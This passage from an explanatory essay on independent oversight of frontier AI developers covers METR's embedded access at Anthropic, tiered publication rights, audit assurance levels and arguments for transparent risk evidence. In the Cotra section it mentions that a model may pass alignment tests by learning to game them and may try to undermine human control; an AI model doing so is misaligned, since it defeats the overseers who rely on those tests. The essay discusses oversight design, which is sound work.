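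Still, shortly before Anthropic's share sale, METR published a conclusion that was awkward for the company. It also reported that its staff had not been unanimous. A reader has more reason to believe a claim from a reviewer who publishes such things than the same claim from the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The November assessment began before the plan to embed evaluators, under which outsiders work at a company for longer and with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the plan in September 2026, and Sam Altman supported it. Later that month, companies pledged in a voluntary White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

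Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

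| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 | METR |

At the upper two levels, an evaluator can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. This improves on the May exercise, in which METR kept quiet about redactions it considered less important. Anthropic is also working with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. It described its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage.

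A Reuters story carried by NDTV adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Both companies still choose their own reviewers. OpenAI followed in November with its agreements, and was soon disputing their scope with Apollo Research. Embedding has therefore begun at both companies, but on different terms.

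### Check the claims, or produce the evidence first?

The idea that developers should make checkable claims predates all these arrangements. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, defined verifiable claims as statements specific enough that evidence and argument can show how likely they are to be true. It proposed third-party audits, rewards for people who find safety problems, and a way to share incident reports. It also suggested that a developer measure one project's computing power in great detail, to see whether others could do the same. A compute declaration would need this kind of record.

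*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits, based on how much confidence each can justify. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A reader who knew an audit's level would know roughly what kind of dishonesty it could have missed, which they couldn't learn from the word "audited" alone.

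Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. In her view, no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests because it learned in training to game them.

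An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had run all the tests it described without helping readers judge the danger. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could check the investigators' judgement. Rival companies would also learn safety practices from one another, and lenient evaluators would be easier to spot. The November assessment fell well short of this standard, as METR itself recognised.

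The 2020 and 2026 proposals partly avoid a drawback of publishing evidence first. An auditor can confirm a narrow claim and keep the supporting records secret, whereas open investigators have to reveal the records or ask for trust again. The two approaches also suit different statements. "6 per cent of research compute in the week of 13 July, with mixed work excluded" is precise enough for an auditor to check now, but nobody can yet verify that a model is safe, because people disagree about what would count as proof.

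The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, proposes a much more radical policy of "total research transparency" in *Plan A* (2026), its design for an agreement between the United States and China. Anyone could see almost anything that AI researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. The exceptions would be model weights, customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information.

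Cotra, who had to justify each question to the companies in advance, finds total transparency attractive. Competing researchers know best where to look and could spot a forbidden practice themselves, so regulators wouldn't need to write a rule for every borderline case. She admits that it would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China, and she expects a more limited system based on outside audits. The earlier race models raise another concern, because total transparency would show close rivals exactly how close they were. The proposal makes more sense as part of an enforced agreement to slow down than as something one developer does alone.

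Critics of voluntary access worry that a reviewer who depends on a company's goodwill will hold back. METR says its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this reliance influenced both the right to withdraw silently and its judgement calls. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. One reader of the May report commented that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

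METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. It is therefore in a better position than the auditors in Gujarat, whom the plants paid directly. It still faces pressure over access, because a company can decline to invite it back. Smaller evaluators may face pressure over both payment and access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a viable business model.

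METR's autumn reviews are evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, because METR published several conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. But Anthropic may be unusually willing to tolerate such conclusions, and it isn't publicly known which companies have refused to invite METR. A law that gave evaluators a right of access, and let a regulator choose which ones used it, would remove much of their dependence on developers. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but developers will still hire their auditors.

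In the meantime, METR's embedded team could probably do the auditor's check of the compute figure described earlier without new legislation, since compute records are not in the three categories Anthropic has placed off limits. The evaluators could then publish the share they found and the number of labels they disagreed with, without showing rivals how to train a better model.
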